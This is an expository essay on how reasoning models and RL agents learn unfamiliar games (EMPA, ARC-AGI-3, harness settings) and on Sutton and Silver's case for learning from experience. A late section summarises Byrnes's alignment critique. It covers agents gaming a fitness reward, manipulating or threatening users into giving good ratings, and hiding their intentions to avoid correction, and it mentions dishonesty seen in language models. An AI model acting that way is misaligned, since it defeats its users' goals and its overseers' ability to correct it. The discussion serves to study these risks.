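Botos and colleagues gave the same games to people and to eight reasoning models, which are language models trained with RL to write out their thinking before they answer. Five were Qwen models and three were DeepSeek models. The games belong to the family that EMPA was built for, in which the player has to find out what each object does and how to win. In Lemmings, for example, small creatures walk towards deadly pits, and the player has to dig tunnels that lead them to safety.

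Each of the 32 people played six games in a brain scanner. There were seven different games in total, but the researchers count 12 because two groups played slightly different sets. Each game had nine levels, with 60 seconds for each level. People saw the objects as coloured squares. The models received the same objects as a text list of colours and positions, so the models couldn't recognise a key by its name. A model had to win a level twice in a row to move on.

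The main measure is the number of steps a player took to win a level for the first time. To compare a model with people, sort each set of step counts from shortest to longest and match them in order. The distance between the two sets is the average of

|ln(model's steps) − ln(people's steps)|

over the matched pairs. A model that always took twice as many steps as people would have a distance of ln 2, or about 0.69. (The logarithms appear to be natural ones, judging by the medians in the paper.)

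| Player | Distance from people | Typical factor | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.28 | 1.3 | At most 55% |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.65 | 1.9 | 59% |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 22 | 28% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 25 | – |

The last two agents trained on each game from random weights. All eight language models were far closer to people than those two agents were, and seven were also closer than EMPA.

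However, the distance covers only levels that a player won. The smallest Qwen model solved 11% of levels, yet its distance was smaller than EMPA's because it was quick on the few it solved. People solved 75% of levels, and the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65%. The strongest models came close to people on Bait and Zelda but did far worse on Lemmings and Avoid George, in which the player has to keep a crowd calm while dodging an enemy.

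Many models were also slow to improve on a first win. People needed a median of 32 steps to win a level again, EMPA needed 34, and the language models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. The language models often repeated their first winning route exactly, including its detours, even when they had described a shorter one in their reasoning. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models almost never did.

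The models had help that could make them look quicker. In the main results, their instructions described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. Zelda and Lemmings are also based on famous commercial games, and the rule files for all the games are online. Hiding the names makes it harder for a model to use anything it has read about them, but doesn't rule it out. People may have known the commercial games too.

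### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, tried to avoid familiar games by making 135 new ones for testing AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes these games, in which the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing explains the controls or the goal. The designers allowed only ideas close to Spelke's core knowledge, such as objects, simple geometry, bouncing and characters that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and pictures of things like keys, as well as conventions such as green for "go".

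They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. The foundation published 25 of the easier games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It uses half of the private games to test commercial models and half for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

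(h / a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating people. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%. The official test stops a model that has used five times the typical human number, by which point a win would be worth only 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. Thinking is free, however long it takes.

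Most people would score well below 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The number h is the median among the people who completed the level, so those who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play logs that the average tester scored 48%.

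### From half a percent to nearly 100

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. A model could get that score by matching people on the first level of one game in 13 and failing everything else. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still scored below 1% when ARC Prize analysed 160 of their games, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose quickly.

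| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure must refer to the setup that preserves reasoning, since a model that efficient would score far more than 62.7%. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track objects and plan moves. EMPA also used explicit rules, but its designers supplied the language for them.

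*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize released its December results on December 4. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup. Tufa Labs won the separate competition, in which winning programs have to run offline, with 72.56%.

### Starting again after every move

The software around a model, often called a harness, controls what the model sees before each move. OpenAI examined the harness after GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8%. The harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

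The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each copy of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 copies. In a game that takes hundreds of moves, a model would lose the record of the early experiments from which it had learned how the game works.

OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and continued from a summary when the conversation grew too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder says this beats Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score appears to come from the harder private games.

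Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and weren't made for this test. ARC Prize is much warier of harnesses that contain strategies for its games, because the scores may then partly reflect human insight. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

### Did pretraining supply the speed?

Pretraining is an obvious explanation for the difference between language models and agents that train on each game from scratch. Botos and colleagues found some evidence for it in the brain scans. They fed the models a record of what each person saw and used the models' internal activity to predict the person's brain activity. A trained model's predictions were more than six times better than those of the same network with random weights, although the best correlations were only about 0.1. Removing hints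 from the prompt or 90% of the game's history made little difference. The models therefore seem to have a useful way of representing objects and positions in a new game before they learn its rules. But the trained models had been through RL as well as pretraining, and good representations don't by themselves make a model explore or plan well.

Pretraining alone isn't enough to score well on ARC-AGI-3, since the models that scored below 1% in March had also been pretrained on vast amounts of text. Astra may have had better pretraining, but at least three other things could have contributed to its score.

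A laboratory can use reinforcement learning to train a model on millions of puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself, giving it extensive practice at the type of puzzle in the test. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles instead of games. Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the tests' number code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although its prompt did not mention the tests or the code.

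Keeping games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but the model could still practise on thousands of other invented games. That practice would give it prior knowledge, some of which people who have played many video games also have. The model's knowledge would come from trial and error, though, instead of from human text.

**Long reasoning.** ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort.

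| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More thinking helped a great deal when the model lost its earlier thoughts, but made almost no difference when it kept them. The model probably spent much of the extra thinking working out again what it had lost. Some thinking still seems essential, because as of March 2026, models that answered without it did poorly even on the oldest and easiest ARC puzzles.

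Counting only actions also favours players with unlimited time to think. Astra's 99.9% result cost \$18,817, or about \$340 per game. The people in the brain scanner had a minute for each level. A model that needs fewer moves than a person has learned from less experience, but it may have done far more computation per move.

Some harnesses give the model an external memory where it can store and test what it has learned. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, checked its predictions against everything that had happened so far, and ran it to plan, much as TheoryCoder did. With this harness, GPT-5.6 models scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% for Sol in the official setup. The models' weights were the same in both cases.

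Part of that difference arose because the researchers used a higher setting to rerun any game with a score below 80%, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier, and people who build a harness can study them. Alexis Fox and her co-authors won first prize for research papers in ARC Prize's 2026 contest with a simpler form of memory. They gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search the record with code.

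These results make it hard to say how much of the improvement comes from pretraining. Better memory may let a model use knowledge that it already had but couldn't apply when it kept losing track of its progress. The contributions would then multiply, like a policy's chances of success at each step, so removing any one of them could bring the score close to zero.

Pretraining on text also isn't the only way to learn quickly. EMPA, which had no such pretraining, solved about as many levels as the best language model. On the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That score doesn't show that such a network could learn a new game, because these puzzles come with worked examples and need no exploration.

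### Twice as fast in Super Mario Land

A more direct test is to train a pretrained model and an untrained one by RL on the same game. In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Super Mario Land, a Game Boy game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. They started with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model that can interpret images. At each turn, the model received the current screen, described it, reasoned about what to do and named the buttons to press. The reward was the distance Mario moved forward.

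The pretrained model needed about half as many samples as a convolutional network that started from random weights. It also did not need a hand-picked set of button combinations, which helps the smaller network learn. Both trained with PPO, and the pretrained model used a small convolutional network as its critic. GRPO and another method without a critic learned little or were unstable on this task, where an attempt often lasts more than 100 turns.

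The twofold saving is small compared with the factor of 22 or more between deep RL and people in the rule-discovery games. One reason is probably that in Mario the agent is rewarded for every step to the right, so even an agent with no prior knowledge soon learns which way to go, and prior knowledge saves less searching. Mario also depends on timing, and a language model may know to jump over a pipe without knowing exactly when to press the button. Before RL, the Qwen model got only about a sixth as far as it did after the full training programme, which also included some supervised examples.

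Super Mario is already familiar to a model trained on text and images from the internet, so the experiment measures the value of relevant knowledge more than the ability to learn a new game. It also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the two agents differed in size and design, and only one reasoned in words. A cleaner comparison would start the same 8-billion-weight network from random weights, but that network would first have to learn to write button names before it could play.

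Fewer samples need not mean cheaper training. As before, let N be the cost of running the network for one step, here the large model, and Nₑ the cost of the environment's step. If the large model needs half as many steps and the small network costs almost nothing to run, the large model is cheaper only when

(N + Nₑ) / 2 < Nₑ, or Nₑ > N.

Each step in the game would have to cost more than a full written response from the model. That could be true for a robot that needs an attendant, but not for a Game Boy game running on a computer.

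### Learning that lasts

Shi and colleagues showed their model only the current screen, with no record of earlier turns, so nearly everything it learned had to be stored in its weights. Training took up to tens of millions of samples. The model gained a lasting skill that carried over to some new levels and related games, and it kept its general abilities.

The models in the other tests learned in context, using information in their input while their weights stayed fixed. DeepSeek V3.2 won each of the first four levels of Bait within about 210 steps in one run. It wrote the most at the start of each attempt and when objects interacted in a new way, and less as it became familiar with the rules. One surprising collision can change the next move of a model that learns in context, whereas an RL agent usually adjusts its weights a little at a time and may need to see the same collision many times.

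When the conversation is deleted, though, the model loses everything it learned from the game. If it plays Bait again the next day, it has to rediscover what the boxes do unless someone has saved its notes. A person who learned the game would probably remember at least some of it. Saved notes can help for a while, but they take up space in the input, and the model has to reread them each time.

A pretrained model's ability to learn in context is stored in its weights and comes from an enormous amount of earlier training. A count of the moves it makes in a new game leaves out that training.

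An agent can also use both kinds of learning in turn. The software agent in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* could find a solution quickly while it had access to the record of its attempts, and could keep the skill after the record was gone.

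## Should agents discover knowledge for themselves or be given it?

Most of the strongest agents learn from people first and practise afterwards. Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main RL algorithms, thinks this gives human knowledge too large a role. His former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, wants to leave human knowledge out almost entirely. Their critics say such agents would waste effort, and some fear the agents would be dangerous. Several of Sutton's arguments, though, are reasons for an agent to keep learning throughout its life, which it could do whether or not it started with human knowledge.

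### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a conclusion from 70 years of AI research. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Knowledge that researchers build into a program helps at first, but it doesn't improve as computing gets cheaper, and it tends to complicate the program.
3. Search and learning keep improving as they get more computing.
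4. So methods based on search and learning win in the long run, and researchers should work on those.

The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks likewise replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

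Sutton says that built-in knowledge and general methods needn't conflict, but that working on one leaves researchers less time for the other, and that they become attached to the approach they have worked on.

A rough calculation shows when this argument is strong. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, knowledge that cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of k is equivalent to 1.5 × log₂ k years of hardware progress. KataGo's Go-specific inputs and shortcuts made training 1.55 times faster, a gain that hardware progress would match in 11 months. Matching a 50-fold saving would take about eight and a half years. In the silent lock with 20 moves, however, a hunch that raises the chance of each right action from 0.25 to 0.5 saves a factor of about a million, equivalent to 30 years of progress, and with 40 moves the equivalent is 60 years. Waiting for better hardware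 is therefore a poor substitute for knowledge when the search grows exponentially with the length of the task, unless the agent can learn the same thing for itself along the way.

Cheaper computing also does little for an agent limited mainly by how fast it can gather experience. A faster chip doesn't shorten the time a robot arm takes to lift a cup. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton himself calls the lesson an observation about one period of history that might not hold for the next 70 years.

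### Written by hand or learned from data

Many developers cite Sutton's bitter lesson as a reason to build larger language models, but he regards those models as a wrong turn. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia, he says they are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They gained ability from enormous amounts of computing, but he expects their reliance on human text to eventually limit them.

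The lesson applies most directly to knowledge that people write into a program. A computer a thousand times faster would not have improved the script that chose when OpenAI Five's characters bought items. Knowledge that a network learns from data improves with more computing power, because a larger network can learn more from the same text and a longer training run can cover more text. This improvement continues until the useful text runs out.

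In two of the four examples in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, the successful methods learned from human data. Modern speech recognition learns from huge collections of recorded speech, and vision networks learned largely from photographs that people had taken and labelled. The essay's history is therefore evidence against hand-coding, but it supports a case against pretraining only if we also assume that human data will run out or mislead.

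The historical evidence doesn't support starting from a completely blank slate either. Sutton notes that vision networks still use convolution and a few built-in assumptions about what can change in an image without changing its content. These survived because they apply to nearly every image. The Atari settings that Hessel and colleagues tested were much more specific and did badly when the agent moved to other tasks.

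### Does human data set a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong agent, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They add that data from an agent's own experience keeps getting better as the agent does, and conclude that future agents will have to learn mostly from experience.

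Silver and Sutton argue that human ratings also limit what an agent can learn. If an expert scores a proposed action before anyone has seen its results, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. For instance, a Go teacher might have marked down AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar corner sequences, but the results of its games showed that they worked. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's results. A person can still provide a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it tasted good instead of judging the recipe.

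Their main example from recent AI is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through RL. This supports adding experience to human data, but it doesn't show that the human proofs were unnecessary.

An agent that only imitates people may well be limited to roughly their level of performance. One that starts with imitation and then practises can outperform them, as AlphaGo did in 2016 and as Xu and colleagues' robot did when it inserted plugs faster than any of its demonstrators.

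Mathematics now provides much stronger evidence. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Claude, a language model. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that volunteers certified the 17-million-line computer-checkable version within a day. OpenAI's AI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is well defined in four dimensions. The written version is 1,147 pages long (Linford, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, 2026). No human text contained either proof, so pretraining on human text doesn't confine a system to what people already know.

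Sutton could accept these results without giving up much. Current language models also train by RL on problems with checkable answers, which is a kind of experience. He told Patel in 2025 that mathematics is a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves. The proofs also drew on human work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the experts who checked the Yang–Mills proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that it relied on earlier research that hadn't received proper credit. The strong form of the ceiling argument is still wrong for mathematics, but text-trained systems may find less that is new in fields where the answers depend on measurements nobody has made.

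### Can human concepts trap an agent?

An agent that learns to think from human examples may also learn human mistakes. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People had to run experiments and revise their ideas to move from one view to the next, so an agent that only imitates would repeat the errors of its period. Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thinking, and expect agents to find more efficient ones.

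But the people who overturned each set of ideas had usually learned it first. Einstein knew Newton's theory well, and astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit was odd only because they had calculated what Newton's theory predicted. This history is a good reason to let agents run experiments, but little reason to keep them from learning what people already know.

Inherited ideas do the most harm when they determine what an agent tries. Suppose an agent thinks an old theory is a million times more likely than a new one. If the new theory correctly predicts results that the old one gives a 50% chance, 20 such results make the two about equally likely. But if the old theory leads the agent to run the relevant experiment only once in a million attempts, getting those results will take about 20 million attempts. For the same reason, the players who walked straight to the princess never found the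 hidden rewards. Better exploration can fix this without removing the knowledge.

Researchers can also get locked into using human knowledge. Sutton told Patel that this is why starting with human knowledge and then adding scalable methods has always been bad in practice, though it doesn't have to be. He admits he is speculating about the psychology. AlphaGo doesn't fit his explanation well, because the team that built it on human games replaced it with a self-taught program the year after it beat Lee Sedol.

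Khurram Javed, another former student of Sutton's, gives a commercial version of the argument in the interview with Sequoia. A new approach usually performs worse before it performs better, and he thinks large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept the initial drop. But at least some of their researchers are considering other approaches. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, lists a change of technological paradigm as one of four routes to superhuman AI, along with larger models, better coordination among agents and AI that improves itself.

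### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" starts from the claim that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. They think this is obvious because the world contains other agents. Two equally complex agents can't each hold a full model of the other, let alone of everything else. An agent's knowledge must therefore be a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it encounters. Since nobody can know that part in advance, the agent has to keep learning.

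However much a new employee knew when she was hired, she becomes useful by learning what her company's clients want and how its systems fail. A language model can learn about typical clients from its training data, but that data doesn't include this company's clients.

Many laboratories hope to get past the limits of human text with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton calls this "a big mistake". Javed objects that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, before experts can generate useful data for a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, they must work out how to navigate that way. When the interviewer pointed out that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulators. He would prefer each agent to build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

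The hypothesis makes a persuasive case for continual learning but gives little guidance on where learning should start. Different parts of the world have a lot in common, such as gravity, arithmetic and English. Baxter's bound of k + W/n examples per task accounts for both what is shared and what differs. Many agents can split the W examples needed to learn the common part, but each still needs k examples of its own. Javed says developers can do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards, and Sutton says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge.

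They object that a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so what it learns from its input, as models did in the unfamiliar games, doesn't last. Javed gives a partial exception. As he understands it, the company behind the coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model using data from many users at once. But he wants a person to be able to teach their own copy something without competing with other users.

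### What people can hand over

The case for giving agents knowledge rests on four main arguments, and Sutton or his co-authors have an answer to each.

| Premises | Conclusion | Sutton's side |
|---|---|---|
| Learning is expensive and copying is cheap | Pay for knowledge once and share it | Copy trained agents, which would save more than learning from people |
| Real trials are slow, and some mistakes are fatal | Learn from other people's trials first | People do this, but it is a small addition to trial and error |
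| Animals learn quickly because evolution gave them a start | Give agents a similar start | Prior knowledge is fine, but gaining more matters most in the long run |
| Conventions exist only among people | Learn them from people | People are part of an agent's experience |

Sutton is right that sharing the work of learning doesn't specifically favour human knowledge. He told Patel that every new child has to learn about the world from scratch, whereas a digital agent could do it once and the next one could start from a copy. But somebody still has to train the first agent, while humanity's books have already been written. Sutton also warns that an agent that absorbs what a distant copy has learned might take in hidden goals or something like a computer virus.

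Patel gave an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich of people who live by hunting seals in the Arctic. They have to know how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat without poisoning anyone. Nobody could work all this out alone, so each generation copies its elders and perhaps makes small changes. Sutton agreed with this account but called such learning a small thing on top of basic trial and error. Even if copying is a small part of how people learn, it may account for a large part of what they know, including facts that could be deadly to discover by trial and error, such as which meat is poisonous.

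Silver and Sutton accept that real experience can be slow to gather. Even a drug designed by AI needs lengthy trials. An agent that ignored the records of earlier trials would have to repeat many of them.

Their answer on conventions is partly convincing. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. An agent could learn English by living among English speakers, or by reading their books. Javed likewise wants agents to learn from human culture as part of their experience. But once an agent may read a whole library, its learning differs less from pretraining. The remaining differences are that the agent chooses what to read, has a goal, and can check what it reads against the world.

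Sutton considers the goal essential. Patel suggested to him that a pretrained model gets some answers right, which gives RL something to reinforce. Sutton replied that prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, and that a language model has no truth to guess at because nothing in its training makes one reply right. The experiments on language models support Patel. Once someone sets a maths problem and rewards correct answers, what the model learned from predicting text works as a first guess about what will earn the reward, even if that training had no goal beyond prediction.

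### What evolution supplies

Both sides use the comparison with animals, so it needs more care. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that animals owe most of their behaviour to brain wiring that their genes help to lay down before birth, and that this wiring also lets them learn quickly. Marcus makes a similar case for building more innate structure into AI. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a reply to Sutton's interview, Karpathy gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run too soon after birth to have learned how by trial and error. He regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, but one that produces something more like a ghost of human writing than an animal.

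Zador also stresses how little the genes can specify. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it holds about 750 megabytes. A brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take about 17,000 times as much space. Evolution must therefore pass on compact rules for growing and training a brain, along with drives such as hunger. A language model with a trillion weights, storing about 2 bits in each, holds about 250 gigabytes, more than 300 times as much as the genome. Animals are good evidence that a learner needs a head start, but theirs seems closer to a well-chosen architecture and reward than to a large store of knowledge.

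Sutton draws the opposite lesson from animals. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and that squirrels don't go to school. Infants wave their hands about and see what happens, without examples of which muscles to use. Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's exact movements for saying "Paris", he would produce a different sound.

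The point about muscles is fair, and OpenAI met the same difficulty when it had to work out which keys people were pressing in Minecraft videos. But hearing a word gives a child a sound to aim for, which makes finding the right movements much easier than babbling with no target. The squirrel is also not a counterexample to Zador's argument, because it is born with a brain that evolution shaped for climbing and finding food.

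EQT Ventures' *on a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*, an investor's account of Ineffable Intelligence, uses evolution to argue for self-discovery. Evolution had no intelligence to imitate and its only feedback was survival, yet it produced minds that do mathematics on about 20 watts. This shows that learning without a teacher can work. But evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of animals, so it is a poor guide to what a company could do.

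### Are agents trained on human text safer?

An agent that learns from reward alone might be harder to understand and direct than one that started with human writing. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data may make AI harder to interpret, and that agents pursuing long-term goals by themselves give people fewer chances to step in.

Silver and Sutton also claim some advantages. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it, and its reward could change too. In their scheme, a user sets a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's satisfaction then adjusts that network. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would alter its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Physical experiments also take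 time, which might limit how fast AI could improve itself. Silver and Sutton say that none of this guarantees an agent with the right goals.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of RL agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this kind but thinks the plan for directing it would fail. An agent can raise its fitness reward by strapping the user's step counter to a paint shaker. At two steps a second, the counter would record 172,800 steps a day while the user sat still. A more powerful agent might force the user to exercise. If the reward also depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent can gain by manipulating or threatening the user into reporting it. Byrnes argues that having the system choose among many rewards doesn't help if every one of them leads a capable agent to do something terrible.

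Even a good reward might not produce the intended goals. Byrnes considers agents that choose plans with a learned value function, which may be wrong about plans unlike any they have tried. He compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but they have learned to value staying off it, and some take medicine that blocks its effect. An agent could likewise come to oppose its own reward and act to change it.

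Developers currently deal with such problems by switching the agent off, correcting the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, even for the dishonesty that some language models showed in 2025. It would stop working once an agent could foresee the correction and avoid it by hiding its intentions. Silver and Sutton's plan to correct the reward by trial and error depends on the agent not doing this.

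Byrnes thinks language models differ from RL agents because of how pretraining works. Training on text in which people write a certain word in a certain context makes a model more likely to write that word itself, so it picks up human behaviour directly. An RL agent that watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns only that queuing leads to ice cream, and gains no wish to respect the queue. Most people do have such a wish, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives, and nobody yet knows how to write those drives into a reward. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) adds that programmers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. A language model will usually understand "improve my fitness" in the ordinary sense, while a reward formula based on step counts is applied exactly as written.

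He argues more convincingly that Silver and Sutton have no adequate plan than that their agents would almost certainly turn on people. He supports the second claim with reasoning and examples, since nobody has built an agent capable enough to test it. Agents that learn from human writing could also pick up bad behavior as well as good, because it contains plenty of lying and manipulation.

More RL may also weaken the protection that pretraining gives. Byrnes himself sees small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour in language models trained this way. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with human text, but its reasoning still became hard to read when DeepSeek rewarded only the answers and their format. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September 2026 mathematicians were struggling to follow the solution by OpenAI's agents to the Navier–Stokes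 problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof that is hard to follow doesn't mean the system behind it has bad motives. But a computer can check a proof that nobody understands, and there is no comparable way to check an agent's motives.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, in January 2026. In April it raised \$1.1 billion at a valuation of \$5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”*, calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever. Three of the six people the company named as cofounders in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google's cloud service, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

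Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience. Huang and Lin, two of its investors at Sequoia, say in their announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, that it will use no pretraining. This plan is much bolder than the one in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which leaves room for human data. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided a shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable fuel. The comparison could also support starting with human data, the approach he rejects, because fossil fuel can be used to build the first wind turbines, and human data could similarly be used to build systems that then teach themselves.

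Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, has a different aim. It wants agents whose weights keep changing throughout their lives, and it doesn't object to pretraining as such. The main obstacle is that training on something new tends to erase what a network already knows. Sutton proposes to give every weight its own learning rate, so that the usual update becomes

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ is the direction that increases the error and αᵢ says how far weight i may move. If αᵢ is 0.1 for one weight and 0.0001 for another, the same error moves the first a thousand times as far. The network would learn these rates too, and most would be tiny, which would protect old skills. A second algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network otherwise uses up the variety it started with and gradually loses its ability to learn. Sutton and his colleagues published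 it in *Nature* before Oak Lab existed.

Javed told Sequoia that developers couldn't apply these methods to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch so that it could learn how to learn as well as acquire knowledge. Oak Lab aims to build a network with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible with today's hardware but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

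As of December 2026, neither company appears to have published results of its own. This is only weak evidence against them, because both are young and Javed expected a period of worse performance. Meanwhile, systems that learned first from human text have helped to settle some of the most famous questions in mathematics. AlphaTensor worked without copying a known method, but its designers built its game around a single problem. Ineffable's superlearner would have to make discoveries across many subjects and identify for itself which questions are worth pursuing.
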